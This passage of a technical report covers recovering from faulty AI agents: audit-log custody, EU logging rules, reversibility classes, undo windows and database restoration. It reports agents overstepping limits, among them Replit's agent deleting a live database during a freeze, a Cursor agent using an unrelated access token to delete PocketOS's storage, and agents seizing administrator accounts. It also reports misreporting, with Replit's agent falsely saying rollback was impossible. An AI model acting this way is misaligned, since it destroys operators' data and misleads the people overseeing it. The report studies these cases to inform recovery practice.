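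Separate custody of the logs therefore matters as much as the hashes. The agents in the July incident at OpenAI obtained administrator accounts, which put any log those accounts could edit within the agents' control. Zhang acknowledges that a database administrator could alter the records in Agent libOS. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that resist tampering by agents. The log should be kept on another machine, where the agent's software can add entries but not change or delete them. Bank statements and a counterparty's emails offer a further check because the company doesn't hold the only copy.

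### What a log cannot do

Even a complete log doesn't restore anything. It may show that a file used to have different contents, but someone still needs a copy of those contents and permission to put them back. Similarly, a record that the agent was authorised to make a payment doesn't authorise it to take the money back. In Agent libOS, no log entry can serve as permission for an action, and Zhang would treat any compensating action as a new operation that needs its own authority.

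A log also misses effects outside the tools it covers. If an agent runs a script that changes forty files and contacts three websites, the log may contain only one entry, for the script. Agent libOS controls its own commands for Git, a system that tracks changes to code, but an agent with permission to run other programs could bypass these commands by running Git through one of those programs. Operating-system and network records can fill some of these gaps.

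The log can become a privacy problem. Tool arguments may include names, bank details and the text of messages, and a record of prior state may contain a customer's whole file. aiAuthZ encrypts this material and erases it after a set period, but leaves the log entries in place. The chain can still be checked after the erasure because it covers hashes of the material, not the encrypted text.

If the log stores only a hash of a record's earlier version, staff can prove that an agent changed the record and confirm that a backup copy is the right one, but they can't rebuild the earlier version from the hash. Where privacy law allows, the operator should keep the earlier version itself at least until the undo window has closed.

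### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and this requirement doesn't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III. These include AI for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not a publisher's invoice agent.

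Under the official text on EUR-Lex, the rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, with or without such changes.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and monitoring its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, it doesn't expressly require logs to include the state before a change or an outside reference number, so a compliant log might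 still be of little use for clean-up.

In a related criticism, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions doesn't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. No court has tested this legal argument, since the duty hasn't started, but the argument supports recording who approved an action and what that person saw.

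Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or have it developed) to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6), as published by the European Commission, places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, with the same six-month minimum.

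Six months of logs is ample when someone notices a fault within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but too little when an error stays hidden until an annual audit. Suppose an agent begins to misclassify invoices on 1 January and an accountant notices on 30 September. If the company deletes each log entry after six months, it has lost the entries from the first three months of the fault. Those entries may matter most, because other people have had the longest time to build on the errors they record.

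The legal minimum is therefore a weak basis for choosing a retention period. The operator should keep logs for as long as a fault could plausibly stay hidden, plus the time needed to investigate it. Staff should also suspend automatic deletion on the day they discover a problem, or more of the record will disappear while they work. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data, but such an order can't recover logs they have already deleted.

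## Sorting effects by who can undo them and until when

A log search can turn up thousands of effects, and for each one staff need to know whether anyone can undo it, who can, and how long they have. The company's own administrator may be able to restore a changed file with one command, while reversing a payment may require a bank's help before the end of the day.

### Five classes of recovery

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five Reversibility Classes, R0 to R4. They designed the classes to decide in advance whether an agent may act alone, but the classes can also help sort effects afterwards.

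| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Reading records from a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Committing a set of changes in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Creating a database table, since deleting it can leave a small trace | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
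| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can open a folder | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the effect or make up for it | Publishing a post | Never act alone |

An action with several effects takes the highest class among them, so an action that saves a file and emails it to a customer is irreversible (R4). Any tool the software doesn't recognise also counts as R4.

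The classes don't measure harm. A typing error in a public post is R4 and hardly matters, while a compensable action can hurt people before anyone compensates for it. Staff therefore have to record the severity of each effect separately.

Zhai and colleagues use four classes: idempotent (in their usage, actions that change nothing), reversible, compensable and irreversible. None is equivalent to R3, so their scheme doesn't show whether a repair needs outside help. They call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because the recipient has received it. A clean-up list can record both that nobody can take back what the email disclosed and that a correction may still be worth sending.

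### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration:

- **Record:** someone has kept the full earlier state, in a version history or a copy made before the action.
- **Authority:** whoever makes the repair can already write that state back without another person's help.
- **No outside exposure:** no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

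An agent's edit to a private price list meets all three conditions if the software copied the file first, the agent can still write to the file, and no outsider has opened it. Without the copy, the software that Waghmare and Sufi tested treats the same edit as R4. Even with the copy, restoring the file could erase a colleague's later changes.

An access right is harder to restore. Suppose the agent lets a contractor into a folder of authors' contracts. The log shows who had access before, but the agent may have permission to invite people and not to remove them, so an administrator would have to do it. Removing access prevents further reading, but the contractor may already know what the contracts contain. Waghmare and Sufi generally put access changes in R3, including those that an administrator could reverse in seconds. They acknowledge that R3 therefore mixes two ideas.

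A public post can meet the first two conditions and still fail. If the agent publishes a confidential sales forecast on the company's account, the company knows what the page looked like before and can delete the post, but it can't make readers forget the forecast. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

Some changes fall between these cases because they also notify people. Moving a calendar event, for example, sends an email to everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi rate the calendar change and disregard the notification. Someone who counts the email would choose a higher class.

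Staff should also recheck the conditions on the day they discover the fault, because the class that the software assigned before the action can't reflect later changes. An edit that was restorable on Monday may no longer be restorable by Friday because the backup has expired or a customer has relied on the new price.

### A registry and its review

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. They drafted the labels with AI assistance. They put 333 tools in R0. The other 203 change something, and they labelled 31 of these restorable, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover and 115 irreversible.

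Irreversible tools make up 57 per cent of the tools with effects, but they may account for a much smaller share of an agent's actions. An agent might edit a thousand files for every post it publishes. Each label also describes the broadest thing a tool can do, and separate rules assign a lower class to some narrower uses.

The same caution applies to Zhai and colleagues' reversibility ratio, the share of a task's tools that are either idempotent or exactly reversible. They use it to derive a minimum number of costly actions in a run, but that minimum holds only if the agent uses the costly tools at least in proportion to their share of the toolset.

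Agreement on the registry's labels is weak. Sufi, one of the two coauthors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools. He rated the first nine individually, with explanations, and approved AI-proposed ratings for another 139 in batches. He left two tools from the payment company Stripe unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 of the 148 rated tools, were higher for 67 and were lower for six. The paper states that this review doesn't amount to independent agreement.

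Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. Sufi's ratings matched the labels for 28 of the 34 R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools. Of the 31 tools labelled R1 (restorable), one stayed in R1, fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. This is a problem for clean-up, because wrongly labelling a tool restorable gives staff a reason to put off a repair that may be urgent.

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so difficult cases made up a larger share of it than of the whole registry. If the match rate for each class held across the registry, about 74 per cent of all labels would match, and about 60 per cent of those for tools with effects.

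Many of the differences come from what the rater assumes:

- **Who sees the change.** One rater assumes that an edit to a shared document stays private, and another assumes that an outside client will see it.
- **Who makes the repair.** A deleted record may be restorable for a database administrator and hard to recover for the agent.
- **What might go wrong.** Waghmare and Sufi's classes describe a tool that works as requested, but a rater may also allow for failures.

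Some differences were simple mistakes. For example, an AI suggested R0 for a browser's search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file.

After a fault, staff can check some of these assumptions by finding out whether the notification went out, whether the backup exists and who has permission to restore it. Their list should include the answers alongside the class, since "R1 for the database administrator, backup kept until 30 October" is more useful than "R1" alone.

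### What tool annotations leave out

Ideally, each tool would come with this information. MCP lets the author of a tool attach annotations, and Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the project's own blog, describes the four that concern behaviour. Each is a yes-or-no hint:

- whether the tool only reads;
- whether its changes are destructive;
- whether repeating the same call is safe;
- whether it reaches an open world of outside parties.

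None of the hints can express compensation. An airline can't use them to state that a second tool cancels a booking, that cancelling costs €40, that the option to cancel ends at midnight, or that only the account holder may request it.

The C# documentation for the Model Context Protocol contrasts "destructive" updates with ones that only add something, so the word doesn't mean "irreversible" there. Deleting a file is destructive even if someone can restore it from a backup. A public post counts as an addition, although nobody can recall it.

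Waghmare and Sufi tested how much of their scale the hints could reproduce. They mapped read-only tools to R0 and all other open-world tools to R4. Of the remaining tools, they mapped destructive ones to R3 and the others to R1. No combination of hints leads to R2, the class for compensable tools, so all 13 compensable tools with usable hints ended up in another class, 11 in R4 and two in R1.

The hints and the registry differed on 118 of the 481 tools that could be compared. The hints gave a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Ten tools that the registry labels irreversible had read-only hints. The registry's labels are themselves drafts, so a mismatch is a reason to examine the tool but doesn't prove that its hints are wrong.

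Hints can also be missing or false. By default, the protocol treats a tool with no annotations as potentially destructive, but some clients follow the defaults less strictly than others. A server could also falsely mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, so the specification requires clients not to trust hints from untrusted servers.

The Model Context Protocol's annotations may gain a richer vocabulary later. Its interest group on annotations lists six proposals for changing them, but the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the 28 July revision, lists no change to the four hints.

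A tool's author can use a general-purpose metadata field to record details such as the name of the cancelling tool and the deadline for using it. Ordinary clients ignore entries they don't recognise, so this works best where one company runs both the server and the client. That company could copy the deadline into its audit log with every call, so that staff have it ready after a fault. They would still need to check it against the service's current terms.

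### Searching for a way back

A label such as R2 doesn't specify which actions would undo an effect. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches for those actions before it lets an agent proceed. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. A tool may exactly undo another tool's effect, undo its own effect while some condition holds, or compensate for an effect with a stated loss. The same person also marks tools that use something up or send something outside.

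When the agent proposes a change, POLAR checks these relations against the current state of the system. If the proposal contains several actions, it works backwards from the last one. It gives each step of the possible undo sequence a score from 0 to 1:

- **An exact inverse** scores the author's confidence in the relation.
- **A conditional inverse** scores the same if the condition holds, and 0 if it doesn't.
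- **A compensating action** scores the confidence multiplied by (1 − loss).
- **An irreversible or outside effect** scores 0.

A sequence's score is that of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose an agent tries to book a hotel and a flight (the numbers here are invented). Cancelling the hotel is an exact inverse with a score of 1. Cancelling the flight has a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.20, so its score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.76. The sequence therefore scores 0.76, and POLAR blocks it. If a lower airline fee reduced the loss to 0.10, the score would be 0.855 and the booking could go ahead.

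Because only the weakest step counts, a long sequence can pass even if its many small losses add up to a large one. POLAR totals the losses only to choose among sequences that have already passed.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, business and safety method. Average task reward was higher with POLAR than without a safety check in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two that had scored highest without a check lost 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, five of the six did worse, one by 0.24.

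POLAR's pattern of refusals may explain the retail losses. It blocked 1,745 decisions, 910 because it found no complete way to undo the action, 833 because the action would have had an outside effect, and two because the search became too deep. In retail it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request. The same rule could obstruct a clean-up, because a refund or an apology usually can't be undone either.

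It is also unclear whether the search produced the gains. In a separate comparison with one model on airline tasks, the full system improved the average reward by 0.080. Kang and colleagues then restricted the system to exact inverses, but their airline rules contained none, so it refused nearly every change. This version improved the average reward by 0.087. The agent may have benefited just from being stopped more often.

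POLAR never carried out the undo sequences it found, and nobody independently labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless. For clean-up, its output would be a draft repair plan, and a person would still have to check that each step works and that the company has authority to take it. Someone also has to write the relations by hand for every new set of tools, and the paper doesn't measure how much work that takes.

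### By whom

R3 covers repairs by parties as different as a colleague with administrator rights, who may need a minute, and a court, which may need years. The table separates these parties by what each can do and what might prevent it.

| Who can undo it | What they may be able to undo | What they need | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Changes to its own files, records and settings | The earlier state and permission to write it back | A missing backup, or later work that depends on the change |
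| The platform or bank | Deletions from storage it still holds, or payments it hasn't completed | A request from the account holder, with a reference number | Its own rules and deadlines |
| The counterparty | An order it accepted or money it received | A reason to agree, and perhaps an offer to cover its costs | Refusal, or goods already made or shipped |
| A court | A contract or transfer, by setting it aside or ordering repayment | A legal claim, evidence and someone to bring it against | Cost, legal time limits or a defendant without money |
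| Nobody | Information people have already read, or the only copy of destroyed data | There is no undo, so the work turns to limiting further harm | |

Waghmare and Sufi assess how reversible each action is for a particular principal, the person or agent whose existing powers to undo it are considered. If an agent overwrites a customer record and lacks permission to restore it, the change is R3 for the agent but may be R1 for the database administrator. Staff should therefore look for the person with the most suitable authority to undo an effect before they accept that it is hard to undo.

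Who can undo an effect may also change over time. In the Halden Print example, the publisher could have stopped the €4,180 payment without help until its agent sent the request to the bank. Once the bank had accepted the transfer, the publisher needed the bank's help. If the bank can't retrieve the money, the publisher has to ask the holder of account 0927 to return it, and may have to sue if the holder refuses. Each step usually takes longer than the last and is less certain to work. How long the bank can still act depends on the type of payment and the law that governs it.

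Staff can approach several parties at once, without waiting for one to refuse. The publisher can call its bank and the real Halden Print on the same morning. The bank may be able to hold the money, and Halden can confirm that it never changed its account.

### Until when

An undo window begins when the agent acts, so part or all of it may have passed before anyone notices the fault. The effect of detection latency is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a faulty agent causes 50 effects an hour, spread evenly over time:

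- 60 per cent are file edits, and the company keeps the earlier versions for 168 hours, or seven days.
- 10 per cent are payments that the bank will cancel within 12 hours.
- 30 per cent are messages and other effects with no undo window.

Let *L* be the detection latency in hours, *s*ᵢ the share of effects of type *i*, and *w*ᵢ the window for that type. If the window is at least as long as the latency, every effect of that type is still open at discovery. If it is shorter, only those from the last *w*ᵢ hours are open, which is a fraction *w*ᵢ/*L* of them. Adding up the types gives:

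Share still open = Σ *s*ᵢ × min(1, *w*ᵢ/*L*)

If someone notices the fault after 24 hours, the agent has caused 50 × 24 = 1,200 effects:

1. **Edits:** 60 per cent of 1,200 is 720. The 168-hour window exceeds 24 hours, so all 720 are open.
2. **Payments:** 10 per cent of 1,200 is 120. The bank can still cancel those from the last 12 of the 24 hours, so 60 are open.
3. **Effects without a window:** there are 360, and none is open.

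The total is 720 + 60 = 780, or 65 per cent of 1,200.

If nobody notices for 14 days, or 336 hours, there are 50 × 336 = 16,800 effects. Of the 10,080 edits, 5,040 are still open (10,080 × 168/336), as are 60 of the 1,680 payments (1,680 × 12/336). In total, 5,100 effects, or 30 per cent, are still open.

| Detection latency | All effects | Open edits | Open payments | Share open | No longer open, or never open |
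|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 600 | 360 | 60 | 70% | 180 |
| 24 hours | 1,200 | 720 | 60 | 65% | 420 |
| 3 days | 3,600 | 2,160 | 60 | 62% | 1,380 |
| 7 days | 8,400 | 5,040 | 60 | 61% | 3,300 |
| 14 days | 16,800 | 5,040 | 60 | 30% | 11,700 |

In this example, the share of effects that can be undone never exceeds 70 per cent, however quickly someone notices, because the other 30 per cent never had a window. The only way to reduce that 30 per cent is to prevent the actions or hold them for a check. The number of open payments stops growing at 60 after 12 hours, and the number of open edits stops at 5,040 after seven days. After that, the number of effects that nobody can undo by these routes grows by 50 every hour.

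The overall percentage can hide a serious loss. Between 12 hours and three days, the share of effects that can still be undone falls only from 70 to 62 per cent, because edits, which have a long window, dominate the average. Over the same period, the share of payments that the bank can still cancel falls from 100 to 17 per cent. A company should calculate this share separately for each type of effect, and by amount of money as well as number of actions.

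The windows also keep closing after discovery. At the 24-hour mark, the 60 open payments are between zero and 12 hours old, and five pass the deadline every hour. If staff spend six hours completing the inventory before they call the bank, only 30 will still be open. The edits can wait much longer, since the oldest still has 144 hours left. Staff should therefore send the bank a partial list at once, starting with the payments closest to their deadline.

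Real faults are less regular than this. In the Hugging Face intrusion, over 40 per cent of the recovered actions fell on a single day. If most payments happen in the first hour of a fault, a 12-hour window may close on nearly all of them at about the same time. An operator with a good log can skip the formula and calculate each action's deadline from the time it happened.

A repair can fail even while its window is open. The bank may turn down the request, or the saved version may be damaged. The 780 effects in the example are therefore the most that staff could undo.

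Deadlines shouldn't determine the whole order of work either. Staff can remove the contractor's access to the authors' contracts at any time, but each hour gives the contractor more time to read and copy them. A published forecast has no undo window, but deleting it early means fewer people see it. Staff may sensibly deal with both before they cancel a €20 order, even if it can be cancelled only until noon.

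## Restoring files, databases and code without erasing later work

Changes to files and databases are often the easiest effects to undo because the operator controls the storage. Staff need to check that the agent's change is gone and that other people's later work is still there.

### Three ways to restore a file

Suppose a publisher keeps a page of terms for booksellers. On Tuesday a faulty agent changes the return period, and on Wednesday a colleague moves the ordering deadline.

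| Version | First paragraph | Second paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the agent | Orders placed by noon ship the same day. | Booksellers may return copies within 30 days. |
| Tuesday, after the agent | Orders placed by noon ship the same day. | Booksellers may return copies within 90 days. |
| Wednesday, after the colleague | Orders placed by 2 p.m. ship the same day. | Booksellers may return copies within 90 days. |

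When someone notices the error on Thursday, staff can restore the page in three ways:

- **Snapshot:** They put back Monday's whole file. The return period is 30 days again, but the ordering deadline is back to noon and the colleague's work is gone.
- **Guard:** The software puts back Monday's file only if the current file is identical to the one the agent left. Here it isn't, so the software changes nothing and refers the page to a person. The new deadline survives, but so does the error.
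- **Three-way merge:** The software compares Tuesday's version with each of the other two. Getting back to Monday's text means changing 90 to 30 in the second paragraph. Getting to Wednesday's means changing noon to 2 p.m. in the first. The changes don't overlap, so the software makes both, and the page has the new deadline and the old return period.

Restoring a snapshot requires only Monday's copy. Merging also requires the version the agent left, so an operator who saves files only before each action may be unable to merge. A guard can use a hash of that version instead of a full copy.

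If the colleague had instead edited the agent's sentence to read "within 90 days, with a receipt", the merge would stop because of conflicting changes to the same line. The right text is probably "within 30 days, with a receipt", but someone has to ask the colleague, who may have seen and approved the 90 days.

A merge can also complete and still produce a page that is wrong. Suppose the colleague had added "Our 90-day return period covers these orders" to the first paragraph. The software would restore 30 days in the second paragraph and leave 90 days in the first. Someone should therefore read the merged page before it goes back into use.

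### The file tests

Waghmare and Sufi tried all three methods on four small text files, which differed only in their character set and the invisible codes that end each line. They tested each method on each file in four situations, for a total of 48 observations.

| Situation | Snapshot | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file after the agent | Restores the original, 4 of 4 | Restores the original, 4 of 4 | Restores the original, 4 of 4 |
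| Someone later edits another paragraph | Erases the later edit, 4 of 4 | Defers to a person, 4 of 4 | Removes only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| Someone later edits the same line | Erases the later edit, 4 of 4 | Defers to a person, 4 of 4 | Defers to a person, 4 of 4 |
| The software cannot save a copy first | Withholds the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Withholds the agent's edit, 4 of 4 | Withholds the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |

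The last row involves no restoration because the software didn't let the agent edit a file that had no saved copy. In the other three situations, restoring the snapshot reproduced the original file in all 12 tests but destroyed someone's work in eight. A check that only compared the restored file with the backup would have counted all 12 as successes.

The tests are small and artificial. The four files are so alike that "4 of 4" is closer to one result than to four. Each later edit was complete before the restoration began, so the tests don't cover a colleague typing while the software writes. Waghmare and Sufi also supplied the restoration methods, because their classifier only decides whether an action needs a saved copy. The results show how each method can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail in an office.

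### Undo commands in Git and SQLite

Waghmare and Sufi also tested six tools for Git and SQLite, a database that keeps its data in a single file. They ran 16 scenarios with two sample texts each, and a complete repeat gave the same results.

In Git, a commit is a saved set of changes, and a branch is a chain of commits. A common way to undo the latest commit is a soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit and leaves the files alone. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. But when a contributor had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the contributor's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. The contributor's file was still on the disk, so the work itself was not lost. A guard that checked whether the agent's commit was still the latest before resetting prevented the mistake.

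The soft reset failed here because it undoes the most recent commit, whoever made it. Git's revert command adds a new commit that reverses a specific older one. It suits shared code better because it leaves later commits in place, although it can run into the same conflicts as a merge.

The soft reset also caused a problem when the agent's commit had merged two branches. It restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. If someone then committed the files again, Git would record them as ordinary edits and lose the connection to the second branch.

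In both SQLite tests, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo command then deleted the table along with the new row. The database matched its original state exactly, but a person's data was gone. A guard that refused to delete the table preserved the row in both tests.

Changed values needed a different approach. SQLite's own rollback command did nothing, because the tool had already committed the change by the time it returned a result. What worked was a second update with a condition attached. If an agent had cut the price of book 7 from €25 to €2.50, the command would be:

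`UPDATE books SET price = 25 WHERE id = 7 AND price = 2.50`

A conditional update restores the old price only if the agent's price is still there. In the tests, such updates restored the value when nobody else had changed anything and when someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the update matched nothing and left the newer value in place.

This guard checks only one row, so unlike a guard on a whole file, it doesn't block the command when something else in the database has changed. But if a manager had reviewed the €2.50 and decided to keep it as a sale price, the command would still overwrite it. Checking a version number that goes up with every change or approval would prevent this.

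### Point-in-time recovery

If an agent has changed thousands of rows or deleted a whole table, staff may need an earlier copy of the entire database. A nightly backup can be up to a day old, so point-in-time recovery also uses a log of every change since the backup. The software loads the backup and reapplies the logged changes up to a chosen moment, such as one second before the agent's first error.

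How far back a whole database can be restored depends on its settings. Replit, a company that hosts applications and offers a coding agent, keeps seven days of history by default for the production database, which holds an application's live data. Customers can shorten this to six hours or turn history off, and some plans allow 28 days.

Restoring a database on Replit replaces the live data. The customer can then restore to an earlier time but not a later one, so choosing a time two hours too early erases two hours of everyone's work. Railway, another hosting company, restores the database as a new service alongside the live one. This is safer after an agent makes a mistake, because staff can compare the two databases and copy back only what the agent damaged.

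Restoring one of Railway's ordinary backups takes more care because it deletes any backups newer than the one restored. Railway keeps the previous storage volume (a virtual disk), but a customer who picks the wrong backup may have fewer to choose from on the second attempt.

### Later transactions that used the wrong data

Even a perfect correction of the agent's own change may leave errors behind, because other programs have read the wrong value. Suppose the agent cuts the price of book 7 on a busy afternoon:

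1. At 14:10 the agent changes the price from €25 to €2.50.
2. At 14:30 the shop's software reads the price and records an order for 40 copies at €100. The total should be €1,000.
3. At 14:45 another customer enters a new delivery address.
4. At 15:00 the royalty program credits the author with 10 per cent of the order, which comes to €10 when it should be €100.

The best repair is to correct the price, recalculate the order and then the royalty, and leave the address alone. If staff correct only the price, the order and the royalty stay wrong, and restoring the whole database to 14:09 would erase the order and the new address. Changing the database can't settle whether the bookseller has to pay the extra €900.

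Finding the transactions that used the wrong price is the hard part. A database's recovery log normally records what each transaction wrote but not what it read, so it shows the royalty payment but not that the payment depended on book 7. Links between entries in the audit log can show that dependence. Without them, staff may have to examine every transaction after 14:10 that could have used the price.

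Aaron Brown and David Patterson, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a general method for this kind of repair in the early 2000s. They proposed it in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* (2002) and described a working version for an email server in *Undo for Operators* (2003). Their software records each user's request before the server handles it. After a fault, the operator goes through three steps:

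- **Rewind:** return the whole system to a point before the fault.
- **Repair:** fix the cause, for example by removing the bad change or correcting a setting.
- **Replay:** run the users' recorded requests again on the repaired system.

Point-in-time recovery reapplies the changes that the requests produced, so it would reproduce the €100 order if it continued past 14:30. Brown and Patterson's method replays the requests instead. A request for 40 copies would then use the correct price and produce an order for €1,000. The royalty would be based on that amount, and the new address would be kept.

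Replay can contradict what people have already seen. The bookseller, for example, may have a confirmation for €100. Brown and Patterson's software tracks such differences and compensates for them where it can. The method also works only if someone recorded the requests before the fault, and it works best with programs that treat the same request the same way each time. A language model may handle an order differently the second time, so replaying an agent's own work is riskier than replaying a customer's change of address.

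### Reverting code that has already run

When a team reverts deployed code, the earlier program runs again, but whatever the faulty version wrote stays in the database, as it does after a model rollback. According to Replit's documentation, rolling back code doesn't change production data, and restoring the database doesn't change the code.

Suppose the agent releases a new version of the publisher's ordering program on Monday. The new version applies the wrong discount to 300 orders. It also replaces the database column "name" with "first name" and "last name" and deletes a column of delivery instructions. On Wednesday the team reverts the code. The 300 orders still have the wrong discount, and the old program stops with an error when it looks for the missing "name" column.

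Restoring the database to Monday would make it compatible with the old program again, but it would also erase every order and new customer record added since then. For a case like this, Replit recommends restoring the database first, then rolling the code back to the same point and publishing it again.

The team can keep that later work if it repairs the structure before it reverts the code:

1. Add the "name" column back and fill it from the two new columns, including for customers who joined since Monday.
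2. Recover the delivery instructions from a backup restored next to the live database, since no later data contains them.
3. Put the old program back into service and check that it can read and save records.
4. Correct the 300 orders, using the log to tell wrong discounts from genuine ones.
5. Delete the two new columns once nothing uses them.

The first two steps differ because the agent only rearranged the names but destroyed the instructions. The team should therefore list what the release added, moved and deleted before reverting any code. Because customers can still place orders during this work, the team may need to pause the ordering program briefly or copy the latest names across again.

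### Replit's agent and the database it declared lost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work.

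According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Lemkin could therefore have restored his data from the start, and the main obstacle was the agent's false claim. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known then what he knew now.

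The guide warned that the rollback discarded every change after the chosen point, so it was a snapshot in the sense used above. Replit has since separated test databases from production ones, and its session rollback no longer changes production data. Someone in Lemkin's position today would need point-in-time recovery instead, so staff should check the product's current documentation as well as the agent's answer.

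Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that an agent may be a poor choice to repair its own damage, because the error that caused the damage can also spoil the repair. He describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in the folder it had failed to create.

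A person, or a program that doesn't rely on the agent's session, should inspect the actual storage before anyone runs an undo command. The same check is needed when a restored model continues from the faulty version's conversation. Two incidents are too few to show how often agents fail at repairs, but the check takes little effort.

### PocketOS and the backup its customer could not see

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. In April 2026 an agent deleted its production database, and early and later reports disagree about whether the data was lost. They fit together once the events are in order:

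- **24 April:** Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had a login problem while working in a test environment. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and the backups disappeared with it.
- **25 April:** Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published an account of the deletion. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes him as writing that, more than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.
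- **The first reports:** Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, wrote that PocketOS had a usable backup from three months earlier and had permanently lost everything since. Techzine likewise reported that the company couldn't fully recover the last few months. Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
- **27 April:** Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* described the recovery as apparently complete.

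The three-month-old backup was the best copy PocketOS could access on its own, although Railway could still recover a newer one. The first articles were reasonable when they appeared, but anyone who reads only those will conclude that months of bookings are gone.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. The post doesn't identify which copy Railway's engineers used, though a reply on the company's forum mentions a snapshot.

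The agent could delete the volume because Railway accepted its token, which gave access to the whole account. Only Railway's staff could restore the volume. PocketOS owned the data but couldn't see a recent copy or order Railway to look for one. For at least 30 hours, Crane didn't know whether Railway would be able to restore the data.

Railway had given another customer a firmer answer less than two weeks earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban reported deleting the wrong volume on 13 April with the same command that PocketOS's agent later used. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made in the dashboard, not requests sent directly by a program. The employee cited the product's documentation and didn't mention disaster backups. The PocketOS recovery suggests that a customer in this position should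 ask whether the provider's engineers have checked those backups.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions requested by programs, and it now also delays deleting backups. This protects volumes, but a command run inside a database can still destroy its contents without deleting the volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer posting as docrocket-mad described losing bookings and financial records this way and asked for the same help that PocketOS had received. The customer was told in a reply that Railway had safeguards for deleted volumes but couldn't reverse a command the customer had run inside a working database. In another thread, *Database Recovery*, persone950 received an automated answer that Railway doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions.

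An agent with a database password can run the same kind of command, so a company shouldn't count on its provider to repeat the PocketOS recovery. The company needs backups that the agent's credentials can't delete and that its own staff know how to restore. The customer who had lost the bookings had no such backup, but had copied the database's files before restarting anything. A restart might have overwritten some of the database's change log, from which the customer was trying to extract the missing records.

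## Compensating for completed steps and restarting without repeating them

Outside the operator's own storage, staff usually have to compensate for an effect instead of restoring the earlier state. When a task includes several steps with such effects, staff have to decide which ones to compensate for and in what order. They also have to stop the restarted agent from repeating those steps.

### Sagas

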